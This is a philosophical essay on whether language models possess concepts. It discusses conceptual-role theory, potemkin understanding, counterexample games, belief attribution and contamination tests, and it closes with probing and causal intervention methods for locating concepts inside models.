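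A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even if nobody can remove the foam. Peter could likewise have a disposition that never shows, so he might have it even if, as the seminar notes imagine, nothing would ever persuade him. The notes make a better point about dispositions that operate below the level of conscious thought. Whether people have them is an empirical question about human psychology, and even if everyone does, some other being, possibly a language model, might understand "every" without them.

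Another reply appeals to norms. Robert Brandom holds that using a word commits the speaker to certain inferences, and that other speakers can hold her to them. *Understanding as Endorsing an Inference* (Jorgensen, 2008) argues that this social notion of inferential role can meet Williamson's challenge. Peter would have the concept because his use of English makes him answerable for inferences that he refuses to draw. This keeps the link between concepts and inferences, but Peter's judgements no longer have to show that he has the concept. It is also unclear whether a model can commit itself to anything, although its users do criticise its inferences.

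*Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* limits the reach of Williamson's argument in a different way. His cases target the strict view that a person understands a sentence if and only if she assents to it, and they don't rule out less demanding accounts of understanding. For instance, understanding might require accepting most of the central inferences without requiring any particular one.

Williamson also poses a dilemma for anyone who explains a judgement by the judge's understanding. Suppose Sam accepts "every vixen is a vixen" solely because he understands it. If Peter shares that understanding, it can't be the whole explanation, because Peter rejects the sentence. If Sam's understanding instead includes everything that enables him to understand the sentence, it probably includes his general ability to reason, and then it explains far too many of his judgements.

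Dropping the word "solely" from Ludwig's definition of an intuition solves the problem. Sam's verdict on Bob can then express Sam's understanding of KNOW if his grasp of that concept contributes something that his general reasoning could not have supplied. Someone just as clever who lacked the concept could follow the story of the Buick and the Pontiac but would not reach the verdict. Peter's case is not an objection, because one person's judgement can express an understanding that another person's theory overrides.

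### Could training on text produce the right roles?

Piantadosi and Hill applied conceptual-role theory to language models in 2022, when the field was split over whether a model trained only on text could understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed that year agreed that it could, in some non-trivial sense. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued that it could not. They imagined an octopus that listens in on two people's messages and learns to imitate them. It might use the word "coconut" perfectly without being able to pick out a coconut.

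Piantadosi and Hill replied that picking things out is only one part of meaning, and that some concepts don't need it. Stamps that were made of glass, too small to see, or only online would still be stamps if people paid for them in order to have letters delivered. On this view, the concept of a stamp depends on its relations to payment, letters and delivery, and a model could learn these relations from text because people with the concept wrote the text. Whether a model has learned them depends on how its internal states relate to one another.

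They also suggested how a network could come to represent "and" without starting with any logic. The idea comes from a technique called Church encoding, which uses the parts of one system to imitate another. In the textbook version, TRUE is an operation that takes two items and returns the first, and FALSE is an operation that takes two items and returns the second. Now define:

AND(p, q) = p(q, p).

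If p is TRUE, the result is the first item, q. If p is FALSE, the result is the second item, p itself, which is FALSE. So these two ways of choosing from a pair behave exactly like truth values under "and". Training might similarly adjust a network until its states interact as people's concepts do.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that this pattern isn't enough. An electronic AND gate produces a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high, and no one thinks it has the concept of conjunction. They conclude that "and" expresses conjunction in a model's output only if the sentences it joins already express something true or false. They argue separately that a model's sentences don't express anything true or false, because the model lacks the necessary intentions.

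The gate's pattern fits both "and" and "or". Its output is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If 1 stands for true, this is the table for "and". If 0 stands for true, the output is false only when both inputs are false, which is the table for "or". In a person, one of the two states is belief, which guides speech and action, and this settles which table is right. So a conceptual-role theorist can agree that the gate has no concepts. She can also deny that sentences must have content before "and" does, because she thinks they all get their content together. But she needs a reason to think that a model has beliefs, or something that works like them.

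Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) doubt for another reason that the theory applies to models. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, they argue that a model's inferential patterns do not resemble the processing the theory describes, and that the patterns the theory requires involve non-linguistic representations, which models lack. The objection about processing is weaker than it looks, because a role is defined by which states lead to which others, so a brain and a computer could share a role while working very differently.

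Peacocke's condition does exclude some kinds of processing, because the thinker must make the inference on account of its form. A model might infer "it is cold" from "it is raining and it is cold" just because texts that mention rain often mention cold. Invented words would help to test for this. Given "the blick is green and the wug is asleep", a model with the concept should infer that the wug is asleep. We shouldn't require a model to ignore subject matter completely, because people's beliefs about a topic affect their logical reasoning too. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that larger models match this human tendency more closely, on problems that were not in their training text.

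If a model has degrees of confidence, its role for "and" should also respect the laws of probability:

max(0, P(p) + P(q) − 1) ≤ P(p and q) ≤ min(P(p), P(q)).

The upper limit corresponds to inferring each part from the whole, and the lower limit to inferring the whole from its parts. The limits apply to the model's confidence in claims, not to the probabilities it assigns to sentences. Violating them wouldn't prove that the model lacks the concept. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most participants thought that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, though presumably they all understood "and".

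The missing non-linguistic representations matter more for some concepts than for others. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) distinguishes hyper-inferentialism, which needs only inferences within language, from strong inferentialism, which also counts the situations in which people use a word and the consequences of using it. It concludes that a text-only model may fit only the first, while a model that also processes images could fit both. Without perception, RED would lose much of its role, while AND would lose very little. KNOW falls in between, because people often credit someone with knowledge after observing what she could see.

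### Søgaard's comparison of five positions

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the debate by the kinds of meaning each side allows. Inferential meaning concerns relations between pieces of text, such as the step from "she bought a car" to "she bought a vehicle". Referential meaning concerns what words pick out. He finds five positions in the literature and defends a sixth.

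| Position | Inferential meaning? | Referential meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Internal structure | Yes | Yes, because the model's representations are structured like the world |
| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes, because the words come from people who already refer with them |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes, through internal structure and outside links together |

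He places Piantadosi and Hill among those who accept only inference. He suspects that defenders of "syntax only" also hold this view, because models can process text they weren't trained on and are too small to have memorised all their training text.

Researchers have matched words in two languages without a dictionary, by comparing how the words are related within each language. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax or inferential meaning. That doesn't seem to follow, because people who live in similar surroundings write texts with similar patterns, so a successful match could show only that the patterns are alike. Søgaard himself calls the result "weak" referential semantics, because it links the model to other representations of the world and not to the world itself.

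Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots' words refer by imagining a language model already so good at conversation that training it on human feedback changes nothing. The model is identical before and after training, but on this view its words refer only afterwards. Søgaard finds this absurd. An atomist might not, since identical things can represent different things, as when two identical photographs show different twins.

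In another of his examples, which bears more directly on judgements, two models both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". The first relies on the connection between slamming and doors, and the second on a connection between Benny and doors, so only the first has learned anything about slamming.

Søgaard's standard for inferential meaning is low, however. A system meets it by containing a broad network of concepts with recognisable relations, and he allows that even a database such as WordNet can do so. WordNet records that a car is a kind of vehicle but never infers anything, whereas Peacocke requires a thinker to make the inference. One could therefore accept Søgaard's whole position and still doubt that a model possesses any concept in Peacocke's sense.

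### Concepts derived from descriptions

Piantadosi and Hill left the question of how far models had learned the right relations to experiment. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested base models on a reverse dictionary task, in which the model is given a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and has to supply the word. Each prompt began with solved examples. The main model was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, and the main set of descriptions covered 1,854 everyday objects. The model gave the right word about 80 per cent of the time with one solved example and about 89 per cent with 24.

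To see whether the model was only copying, the team sometimes put the description they were asking about among the examples, with a wrong label such as a random letter. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As the team added correct examples for other objects, the model gave the right word more often. The results also stayed similar when the team reworded the descriptions, so the model probably hadn't just memorised dictionary entries.

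The team then recorded the model's internal state just before each answer and calculated how similar the states were for every pair of objects. They compared these similarities across prompts by rank correlation, where 1 means both prompts put the pairs in the same order. The pattern from a single example had a correlation of 0.80 with the pattern from 120 examples. With 24 examples, the correlation rose to 0.97, so the relations between objects hardly depended on which examples were in the prompt. Other models whose patterns were closer to Llama's tended to do better on tests of language and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83.

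The model's similarities partly matched people's. They had a correlation of 0.78 with people's similarity ratings for pairs of words, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed representation. In another test, they predicted which of three objects people had chosen as the odd one out 52 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and the team estimated from people's agreement with one another that no method could exceed about 68 per cent. The model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture, which fits the idea that some parts of a concept's role depend on perception.

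Xu and colleagues take their results to support Piantadosi and Hill's proposal. The results do show that predicting text can produce a stable network of relations that resembles ours, which some critics had thought impossible. But two systems could agree about every similarity between concepts and still draw different inferences. A dog is as similar to an animal as an animal is to a dog, for example, but we can infer "it is an animal" from "it is a dog" and not the other way round. The model's states do contain more than similarities. The team could use them to rank animals by size or danger, for example, and 48 of 52 such rankings correlated strongly with people's ratings. A ranking has a direction, but it doesn't show that the model would draw any particular conclusion.

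The relations between concepts may also not determine what each concept is about. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, imagines a program that draws "red circle on the sea" by choosing from three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds. If we swapped "red" and "green" everywhere, all the relations between its options would stay the same. A network of 1,854 objects is much harder to rearrange without changing the relations between them, so this is less of a worry for Llama than for Havlík's program.

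Xu and colleagues point out the more serious limit that models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text. A model could have an excellent network of concepts and still answer the question about Bob without using it.

So to tell whether a model has the concept KNOW, we should look at the inferences it draws. It should infer that Jill drives an American car if it is told that Bob knows she does, but it should not infer that she drives a foreign car if it is told that Bob doesn't know this. It should do the same for invented people and makes of car. If it passes these tests and still says that Bob knows, it may be like Peter, whose unusual verdict fits the rest of what he says about "every". We could check by giving it more cases of lucky belief. A model with an unusual theory of knowledge should judge them all the same way, and a model that misread the story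 should change its verdict when told that Bob never heard about the Pontiac.

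## How do models judge when given definitions and cases?

People who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. Researchers have tested whether the same is true of language models, and have also given them cases from philosophy. Models often misjudge these cases or change their answers for bad reasons.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

GPT-4o could explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When researchers asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that they didn't. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call such failures potemkins, after the fake villages that were only facades, and argue that no human would give this combination of answers.

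The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025: Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Each model defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy and the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers judged 211 of the 224 definitions (94.2 per cent) correct.

The models then had three more tasks. In classification, a model had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme. In generation, it had to produce an example that met certain conditions, such as a game in which a particular player has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. In editing, it had to change an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept, such as by filling a gap in a haiku.

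The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong, counting only the concepts it has defined correctly. Where guessing would give the right answer half the time, Mancoridis and colleagues double the share, so that a model that guesses scores 1:

potemkin rate = 2 × (wrong answers ÷ questions).

Suppose a model defines nine out of ten concepts correctly. We leave out the tenth and ask 40 yes-or-no questions about the others. The model gets 11 wrong, so its potemkin rate is 2 × 11/40 = 0.55. Random guessing would give about 20 wrong answers and a rate of about 1.

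The seven models' overall rate for classification was also 0.55, so they misclassified about 28 per cent of the examples. The overall rate was 0.40 for both generation and editing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at generation, with a rate of 0.23, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 0.62.

### Can an exam for people test a model?

An exam asks only a few of the possible questions about a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues think a few are enough to test people, because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. For example, a pupil who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

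To state this exactly, let X be the set of all possible examples and definitions of a concept. An interpretation f assigns 1 to each item in X that it treats as correct and 0 to each item that it doesn't. Let f* be the correct interpretation and Fₕ the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions S is a keystone if:

for every f in Fₕ, if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

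So a person who gets every question in a keystone right must have the correct interpretation. This doesn't follow for a model, because its interpretation may not be in Fₕ. A model might answer every question in S correctly and still go wrong elsewhere, in a way no person would. The inference is safe if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do. Otherwise, a high exam score is weak evidence that a model understands, even if the model makes fewer mistakes than people overall.

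This argument is a good reason not to treat an exam score as proof of understanding. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, makes the related claim that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. But the formal definition doesn't allow for slips. Someone who understands haikus may still miscount the syllables in one poem. If f records her actual answers, then f differs from f* on that poem, and she counts as misunderstanding the concept. We therefore need to know what she would answer when nothing interferes, which her actual answers don't always show.

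The assumption that a definition is a good keystone for people is also doubtful. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students memorise definitions to pass exams without understanding much. Maya might learn a definition of knowledge the same way she learned the verdict on Bob. But Sam can tell knowledge from a lucky guess without being able to define either.

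The post's other main objection is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to people. They give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but selected examples don't show how often people would fail. The post's author thinks people would probably make fewer mistakes than the models did, though this is also a guess.

The post also criticises the doubling for making the rates look larger, and halves all three to get error rates of 28, 20 and 20 per cent. The first figure is right, but the other two seem wrong, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate only for classification, where guessing would be right half the time. The models' error rate in generation and editing was therefore probably 40 per cent, higher than in classification.

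### Does the model have a different concept, or no settled one?

A model that misclassifies examples may be applying a concept slightly different from ours, but its answers should then be consistent with each other. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate conversation whether it was an example. The score was again twice the share of disagreements. GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it contradicted itself about a third of the time. The reasoning model o3-mini scored only 0.03.

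GPT-4o's score is hard to explain by a steady but unusual concept. But conflicting concepts aren't the only possible cause of a contradiction. A poet who understands rhyme might fail to find a rhyme for "month" and then admit that her line doesn't rhyme. Finding a rhyme takes more than recognising one, so her failure wouldn't show that she had two conflicting ideas of rhyme.

In another test, they gave models questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers. They also had it write slightly wrong answers and grade those, so that it couldn't do well by approving everything. The potemkin rate was 0.62. They call this a lower bound because the test misses cases where a model misunderstands a concept and approves its own mistake.

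But the rate is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding. In one example, two people's great-grandfathers were brothers. Claude correctly answered that the two people are third cousins, but then graded the answer as wrong. A person who knew exactly what a third cousin was might make the same mistake by losing count of the generations.

The rates are good evidence that the models of 2024 often failed to apply concepts they could define. But no one seems to have published results from these tests for models released in 2026, so we can't assume that current models fail as often.

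### Definitions repaired by counterexamples

The potemkin tests started from a correct definition. Philosophers more often start with a rough definition, look for a case it gets wrong, and revise it. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models do this for 20 concepts, including FRIEND, GAME, TO LIE and TO KNOW. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple first definition of each. One model then described a case that the definition would misclassify, another revised the definition, and the process repeated.

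In some runs, Claude Opus 4.5 played both parts for ten rounds. In others, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. The two authors and three philosophy graduate students judged whether 60 of Opus's counterexamples worked, and Opus judged the same 60.

One early definition of a game was an activity done for fun. Opus proposed a professional poker player who is under stress and isn't enjoying herself. All five people and Opus accepted this as a counterexample, because poker is still a game. Under another definition, neighbours must live close to each other. The proposed counterexample was a rural family whose nearest house was two miles away, and everyone rejected it because two miles can count as close in the countryside.

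On average, the human raters accepted 32 per cent of the counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60 per cent. Of the 300 pairs of a human verdict and the matching verdict from Opus, 108 disagreed, and in 96 of these the person rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted. Opus rarely rejected a counterexample that a person accepted, but it accepted nearly half of those that a person rejected.

The raters did not agree closely with one another either. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement, ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of raters. It was 0.42 between Opus and the human majority, but a majority verdict is easier to agree with than any one person because it evens out individual quirks. Still, Opus agreed with individual raters about as closely as they agreed with one another, with a kappa between 0.23 and 0.46. It differed from them mainly in accepting too much.

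Opus rejected 40 per cent of these 60 cases, although it had invented them all as counterexamples. That looks like the incoherence that Mancoridis and colleagues measured, but the rules of the game explain part of it, because the model had to produce a counterexample in every round, even if the definition had no obvious faults left. In the runs where Opus played both parts, it accepted 69 per cent of the first counterexamples but only 17 to 30 per cent of those in later rounds.

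The definitions did not get much better either. Over 50 rounds, their average length grew from 11 words to 95, and they increasingly became lists of exceptions. Their accuracy, as rated by Opus, rose a little in the first two rounds and then stopped rising. Showing the models the earlier rounds made little difference. Drucker and Mahowald checked Opus's judgements of counterexamples against people's, but not its ratings of the definitions, so the accuracy result is less secure. They also didn't ask people to play the game under the same conditions.

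The raters and Opus also explained their verdicts differently. The raters tended to give short reactions such as "classic!" and to admit when they weren't sure. Opus usually quoted part of the definition and sometimes appealed to experts. For example, it counted children's make-believe as a game partly on the grounds that developmental psychologists do. Four of the five raters said make-believe without rules is not a game. If Opus reached its verdict through the appeal to psychologists, rather than adding the appeal afterwards, it was relying on testimony, as Tom did.

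Drucker and Mahowald raise another worry that applies directly to Bob. Philosophers have written so much about lying, consent and knowledge that a model may have learned good definitions of them from its training text. So the concepts philosophers care most about are among the worst for testing what a model can work out for itself.

### Verdicts about free will

*Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (Knobe, 2025) describes a universe in which everything that happens is completely caused by what happened before. If someone there has a bagel for breakfast, a chain of causes leads from the beginning of the universe to the bagel. Can anyone in this universe be morally responsible for what they do?

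People easily misunderstand such a universe. Some think that a person would eat the bagel no matter what she wanted, although her wanting it is one of the causes. Others imagine that she could have chosen toast given exactly the same past, which the story rules out. We learn little about the concept of responsibility from a verdict based on either mistake. Inarimori, Haruki and Miyazono used a large survey in Japan to study how these misunderstandings and a desire to punish affect people's answers (*Folk Intuitions about Free Will and Moral Responsibility*).

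Researchers often use a model's answers to predict what people would say. The preprint *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* considers whether a model's verdicts could also be better evidence than people's, because a model might avoid human misunderstandings and biases. It uses "intuition" for any such verdict, whatever produced it.

In the preprint's experiment on free will, models understood the deterministic scenarios better than human participants did, but their verdicts were highly sensitive to framing and question order. The preprint concludes that models are not yet a reliable source of philosophical intuitions.

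Good comprehension makes the second result more telling. If a participant changes her verdict when we change the order of the questions, she may have misread the story the first time. Misreading is a less likely explanation when a model has answered questions about the story correctly. Something other than the facts of the case must be affecting its verdict. A verdict that depends on the order of the questions is poor evidence of what the concept of responsibility requires, though it doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept, since people can have conflicting intuitions too.

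A model that does well on comprehension questions may only be repeating philosophy textbooks, which explain at length that determinism doesn't make our wishes irrelevant. A better check would be to ask the model what would have happened in the universe described if the person had wanted toast.

### Confirming a false belief

If Anna sincerely says that she believes the Earth is flat, then she believes it, whether or not it is true. Earlier work found that models tend to miss this point when a user's belief is false. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested ten models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,000 claims, half of them false. A typical prompt contained the statement "I believe that X" and the question "Do I believe that X?" The options were yes, no and undeterminable,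 and the correct answer was always yes.

They measured the gap between a model's accuracy on true claims and on false ones. A model that considered only what the user had said would have a gap of zero. With "believe", the average gap was 28 percentage points. Across 18 expressions, the gap ranged from 50 points for "I vaguely remember" to −14 for "I seriously doubt".

One explanation is that the models lack the ordinary concept of belief and treat belief like knowledge, which does require truth. Nguyen and Salim argue instead that the models have the ability they need but answer the wrong question. When a model reasoned in writing, it often began to check whether X was true. When X was false, responses that did this were right 25.1 per cent of the time, while the others were right 75.8 per cent of the time.

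To test this explanation, they told the models not to check the facts. Accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" combined. Telling the models to check the facts lowered it to 37.2 per cent. A single sentence is unlikely to have given the models a new concept, so this is good evidence that many of the earlier errors were not due to a missing concept.

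The result for "seriously doubt" suggests that the confusion is slightly more complicated. The models were less accurate on true claims, as we would expect if they were judging whether the user was right to doubt X. If they were simply answering "Is X true?", they would have been more accurate on true claims, because they would say yes and the scoring would count this as correct.

However, the correct answer was always yes, so an instruction that merely made a model say yes more often would also have raised its score. Nguyen and Salim changed the order of the options and showed that the models were not just picking the first one, but this doesn't rule out a preference for the word "yes". One could test for this by telling a model that Anna believes the Earth is flat and Sam believes it is round, then asking whether Sam believes it is flat. A model that has the concept should answer no. Nguyen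 and Salim suggest similar questions, such as "Do I not believe X?", for future work.

*Assertion and Belief* (2026) reports a related test in its study of Moore's paradox, the oddness of saying something like "It is raining, but I don't believe it". Gemma 31B gave a probability of 0.97 that a speaker would assert a claim she knew was true. When she had no evidence, it gave a probability of 0.90 that she would say she didn't know. So this model's answers distinguish between having and lacking evidence, but both cases are simple, and neither involves luck like Bob's.

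### Competence, performance and contamination

Linguists distinguish a speaker's competence, her knowledge of the language, from her performance, what she says on a given occasion. A tired speaker may say "the keys is on the table" and still know that it is wrong. The same distinction applies to concepts. If a model has the concept but gets a case wrong because it answers the wrong question or loses count, it has made a performance error.

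Contamination usually has the opposite effect and produces correct answers without competence. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares immediate answers with answers after reasoning in five leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards one. All five models judged pulling the lever permissible and described their approach as utilitarian. Philosophers have discussed the case for decades, so the models could have agreed because they share a concept of what is permissible, or because they were trained on the same discussions.

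Researchers can test whether a model relies on familiar wording by changing a few words so that the meaning changes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and CENTAUR on 30 moral scenarios from an earlier study. The models' ratings matched people's on the original scenarios but matched them much less closely after slight rewording. For example, people rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about equally.

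The paper concludes that models generalise from similar wording and not from similar meaning. That fits the results well, but so would a performance error, since a careless reader might see "convicted prisoners" and miss the word before it. We could ask the models whether the prisoners were guilty. If they answered correctly and still rated the campaigns equally, carelessness would be a much less likely explanation. The models are also fairly old, and two are small or cheap versions that a current leading model would easily outperform.

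A drop in performance on new cases doesn't prove contamination unless the new cases are as easy as the old ones. People's scores provide a check. If M stands for the model's accuracy and H for people's, the extra drop is:

(M on old cases − M on new cases) − (H on old cases − H on new cases).

Suppose a model's score falls from 90 per cent on the old cases to 70 per cent on the new ones, while people's falls from 90 to 85. The new cases are a little harder, which accounts for 5 points of the model's drop. A likely explanation for the other 15 is that the model remembers the old cases, especially if they were widely available before its training ended.

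Mancoridis and colleagues used new cases when they took poems from competitions held after the models' training cutoffs. A model could not have memorised whether such a poem was a haiku. But new cases are no protection against a rule like Ruth's, unless they include some in which the rule gives the wrong answer. Several controls together do more than any one of them:

| Change to the test | A competent judge should | Another explanation predicts |
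|---|---|---|
| New case of the same kind | Usually give the right verdict | A model relying on memory does worse |
| Paraphrase with the same meaning | Keep the verdict | A model relying on wording may change it |
| Small change that reverses the right answer | Change the verdict | A model relying on memory or a crude rule may keep it |
| Reversed order of options | Keep the verdict | A model that prefers one position changes it |
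| Clearer question | Make fewer slips | A model without the concept improves little |

Averaging a model's verdicts over both orders of the options can hide a bias towards one position. Suppose we ask a model 100 times whether Bob knows or only believes, with "knows" first in half of the questions. A model that always picks the first option will say "knows" 50 times. A model that has no preference for position but is evenly divided about Bob will also say it about 50 times. Because the averages don't distinguish these models, researchers should also report how often the verdict on a single case stays the same when the order changes.

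Contamination can cause errors as well as successes. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which models had to spot altered definitions. Every model missed 69 of the false definitions. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one of the other models rejected. One concerned a standby component, which takes over when a failure occurs "in a primary element". The altered version left out those words, so it no longer stated what had to fail.

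Sometimes a model identified the problem with a definition while reasoning but accepted the definition anyway. The paper suggests that the model's confidence in a well-known definition overrode its own analysis. If so, the model would have done better to judge the words in front of it than to rely on stored text. But a human engineer might also accept the definition because she fills in the missing words without thinking, a slip she could make only if she already knew the term.

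### Are people's verdicts any steadier?

It would be unfair to conclude that models lack a concept because of failings that people share, such as moral verdicts that shift with the order of the cases. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked models which of two acts was worse and presented each pair in both orders. According to the paper, it is unsettled whether order and wording affect models more than people.

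*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) includes a survey of people as well as tests of models. It used deliberately ambiguous dilemmas in which people could either follow or break a rule. In the basic versions, people preferred breaking the rule with a probability of 0.568, so opinion was nearly even. Three changes to the context each made breaking the rule more popular. The largest measured shift, 0.122, came from a change involving personal relationships. That shift need not be a mistake, because many people think we owe more to our friends than to strangers, whereas a change in the order of the options is never a good reason to change one's mind.

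Instability in a close case is therefore less serious than instability in a clear one. A small change can be enough to switch the answer of someone who is evenly divided, but if a change of order made her deny that Bob believes what he sincerely says, we would wonder whether she had understood the question. To compare people and models fairly, researchers should test both with the same cases and the same changes, and focus mostly on cases where nearly everyone agrees.

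People usually respond to changes that matter. In the study of the prisoners, people changed their ratings when the prisoners' guilt changed, but the models mostly did not. This failure counts more heavily against the models' competence than an order effect does, because the content of a concept should make a judge respond to facts like guilt.

Judging more consistently than people do is also not enough to show understanding. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) used a survey in which more than 500 physicists and philosophers rated 30 statements about science, such as "Electrons exist". They instructed a model to impersonate each participant, with that person's background and beliefs. The average answers of the real and impersonated participants differed by only a few per cent, but the answers given by the impersonated scientists were more coherent than those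 of the real ones. That may be because a description of a scientific realist is simpler than an actual scientific realist. A model that plays a part consistently may be following what the description implies, so we would still need to know how it judges when it isn't playing a part.

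## Can evidence from inside a model show that a concept produced the judgement?

A program could correctly answer forty test questions about who knows what by finding each question in a table and printing the answer beside it. Ned Block's imaginary conversation machine, nicknamed "Blockhead", does the same on a vast scale. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses it as the extreme case of a system that mimics intelligence by memorising. Nobody could build the full machine, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, strings of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But forty questions need only forty rows, so a table could pass any test whose questions its maker had seen.

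Such a table would give the same verdict on Bob as Sam does, but without Sam's understanding. New cases rule out a table of old ones, but they don't show what produces the answers. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), the philosopher Céline Budding describes a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its answers fit the rule that cats have pointy ears and the rule that cats have slitted pupils equally well. The network's answer to a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule describes its answers better, but not what inside the network leads to them.

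### One cause for a family of verdicts

Budding's paper builds on an account of tacit knowledge that Martin Davies published in 1990. Davies placed tacit knowledge between consulting a written rule and merely behaving as the rule describes. On his account, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single internal state or mechanism is the common cause of all the answers that the rule covers, even if the rule isn't written anywhere in the system.

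Under the rule that someone who is right only by luck does not know, Bob does not know. Neither does a woman who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, or a farmer who mistakes a dog for a sheep when a real sheep happens to be hidden behind it. If a model answers that none of the three knows, it may have an internal state that represents this kind of luck and leads to all three verdicts, or it may have memorised the answer to each story.

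To find out, researchers could change whatever leads to the verdict on Bob, so that the model now answers that he knows, and then ask it about the others.

| Question | Usual answer | After the change, if there is a common cause | After the change, if the model memorised each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Bob know that Jill drives an American car? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the woman know what time it is? | No | Yes | No |
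| Does the farmer know there is a sheep in the field? | No | Yes | No |
| Has Bob heard about the theft? | No | No | No |
| Does Bob believe that Jill drives an American car? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The questions about what Bob has heard and believes test whether a change only made the model more inclined to say yes. Such a change would also make it answer that Bob has heard about the theft.

This method also answers an objection that W. V. Quine raised against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the rules of grammar. Quine objected that many sets of rules fit what a speaker says, so it is unclear how anyone could tell which set guides her if she can't state it. Davies replies that different rules group her judgements differently, and a change to the common cause of one group should alter those judgements together.

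Davies doubted that neural networks could qualify. He required all the inputs that engage a common cause to share some internal feature, and networks represent "coffee" a little differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that language models place inputs with similar meanings close together in their internal space, which may be enough to send them along the same path. That is plausible for two phrasings of one fact. But Bob's story and the story of the clock have hardly any words in common, so a model would place them together only if it had already represented what they share, which is what we are trying to find out.

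An internal state can be the common cause of a model's judgements without being a concept. Budding mentions the objection that a speaker can have tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule without having the concepts to state it. Tacit knowledge tends to serve one narrow purpose, such as forming sentences, while people use a belief for many purposes. An internal state that affected only answers to "Does she know?" would be too narrow to be the concept of knowledge. The concept should also affect the model's inference from "Bob knows that Jill drives an American car" to "Jill drives an American car".

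### From reading a state to changing it

Researchers usually begin by decoding, which means reading information from a model's activations. At each layer, the activations form a long list of numbers, x. A linear probe has its own list of weights, w, and a constant, b, and it computes:

w · x + b.

To look for the concept of luck, researchers would label many stories by whether the character is right only by luck. They would then adjust w and b until the result was positive for the lucky stories and negative for the others, and test the probe on new stories.

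Beckmann and Queloz point out that what a probe learns to detect depends on the contrasting examples used to train it. A probe trained to separate texts about politicians from texts about the weather may learn to detect politics, or people in general. Likewise, a probe trained to pick out lucky stories may learn to detect thieves if every lucky story in the training set has a thief in it.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the model's activations correlate with whether a story is lucky or unlucky. The model may not use the difference in activations when it answers. A probe could presumably also detect whether Bob's friend is called Jill or Joan, but that would not show that the name leads to the verdict.

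A causal intervention changes the activations and leaves the story as it is. If v is a direction of length 1 that seems to stand for some concept, researchers can strengthen the concept or remove it:

strengthen: x′ = x + αv

remove: x′ = x − (x · v)v.

If changing a direction in the model's activations changes its answers in the way we would expect from the concept, and other changes of the same size do not, the model was probably using that direction.

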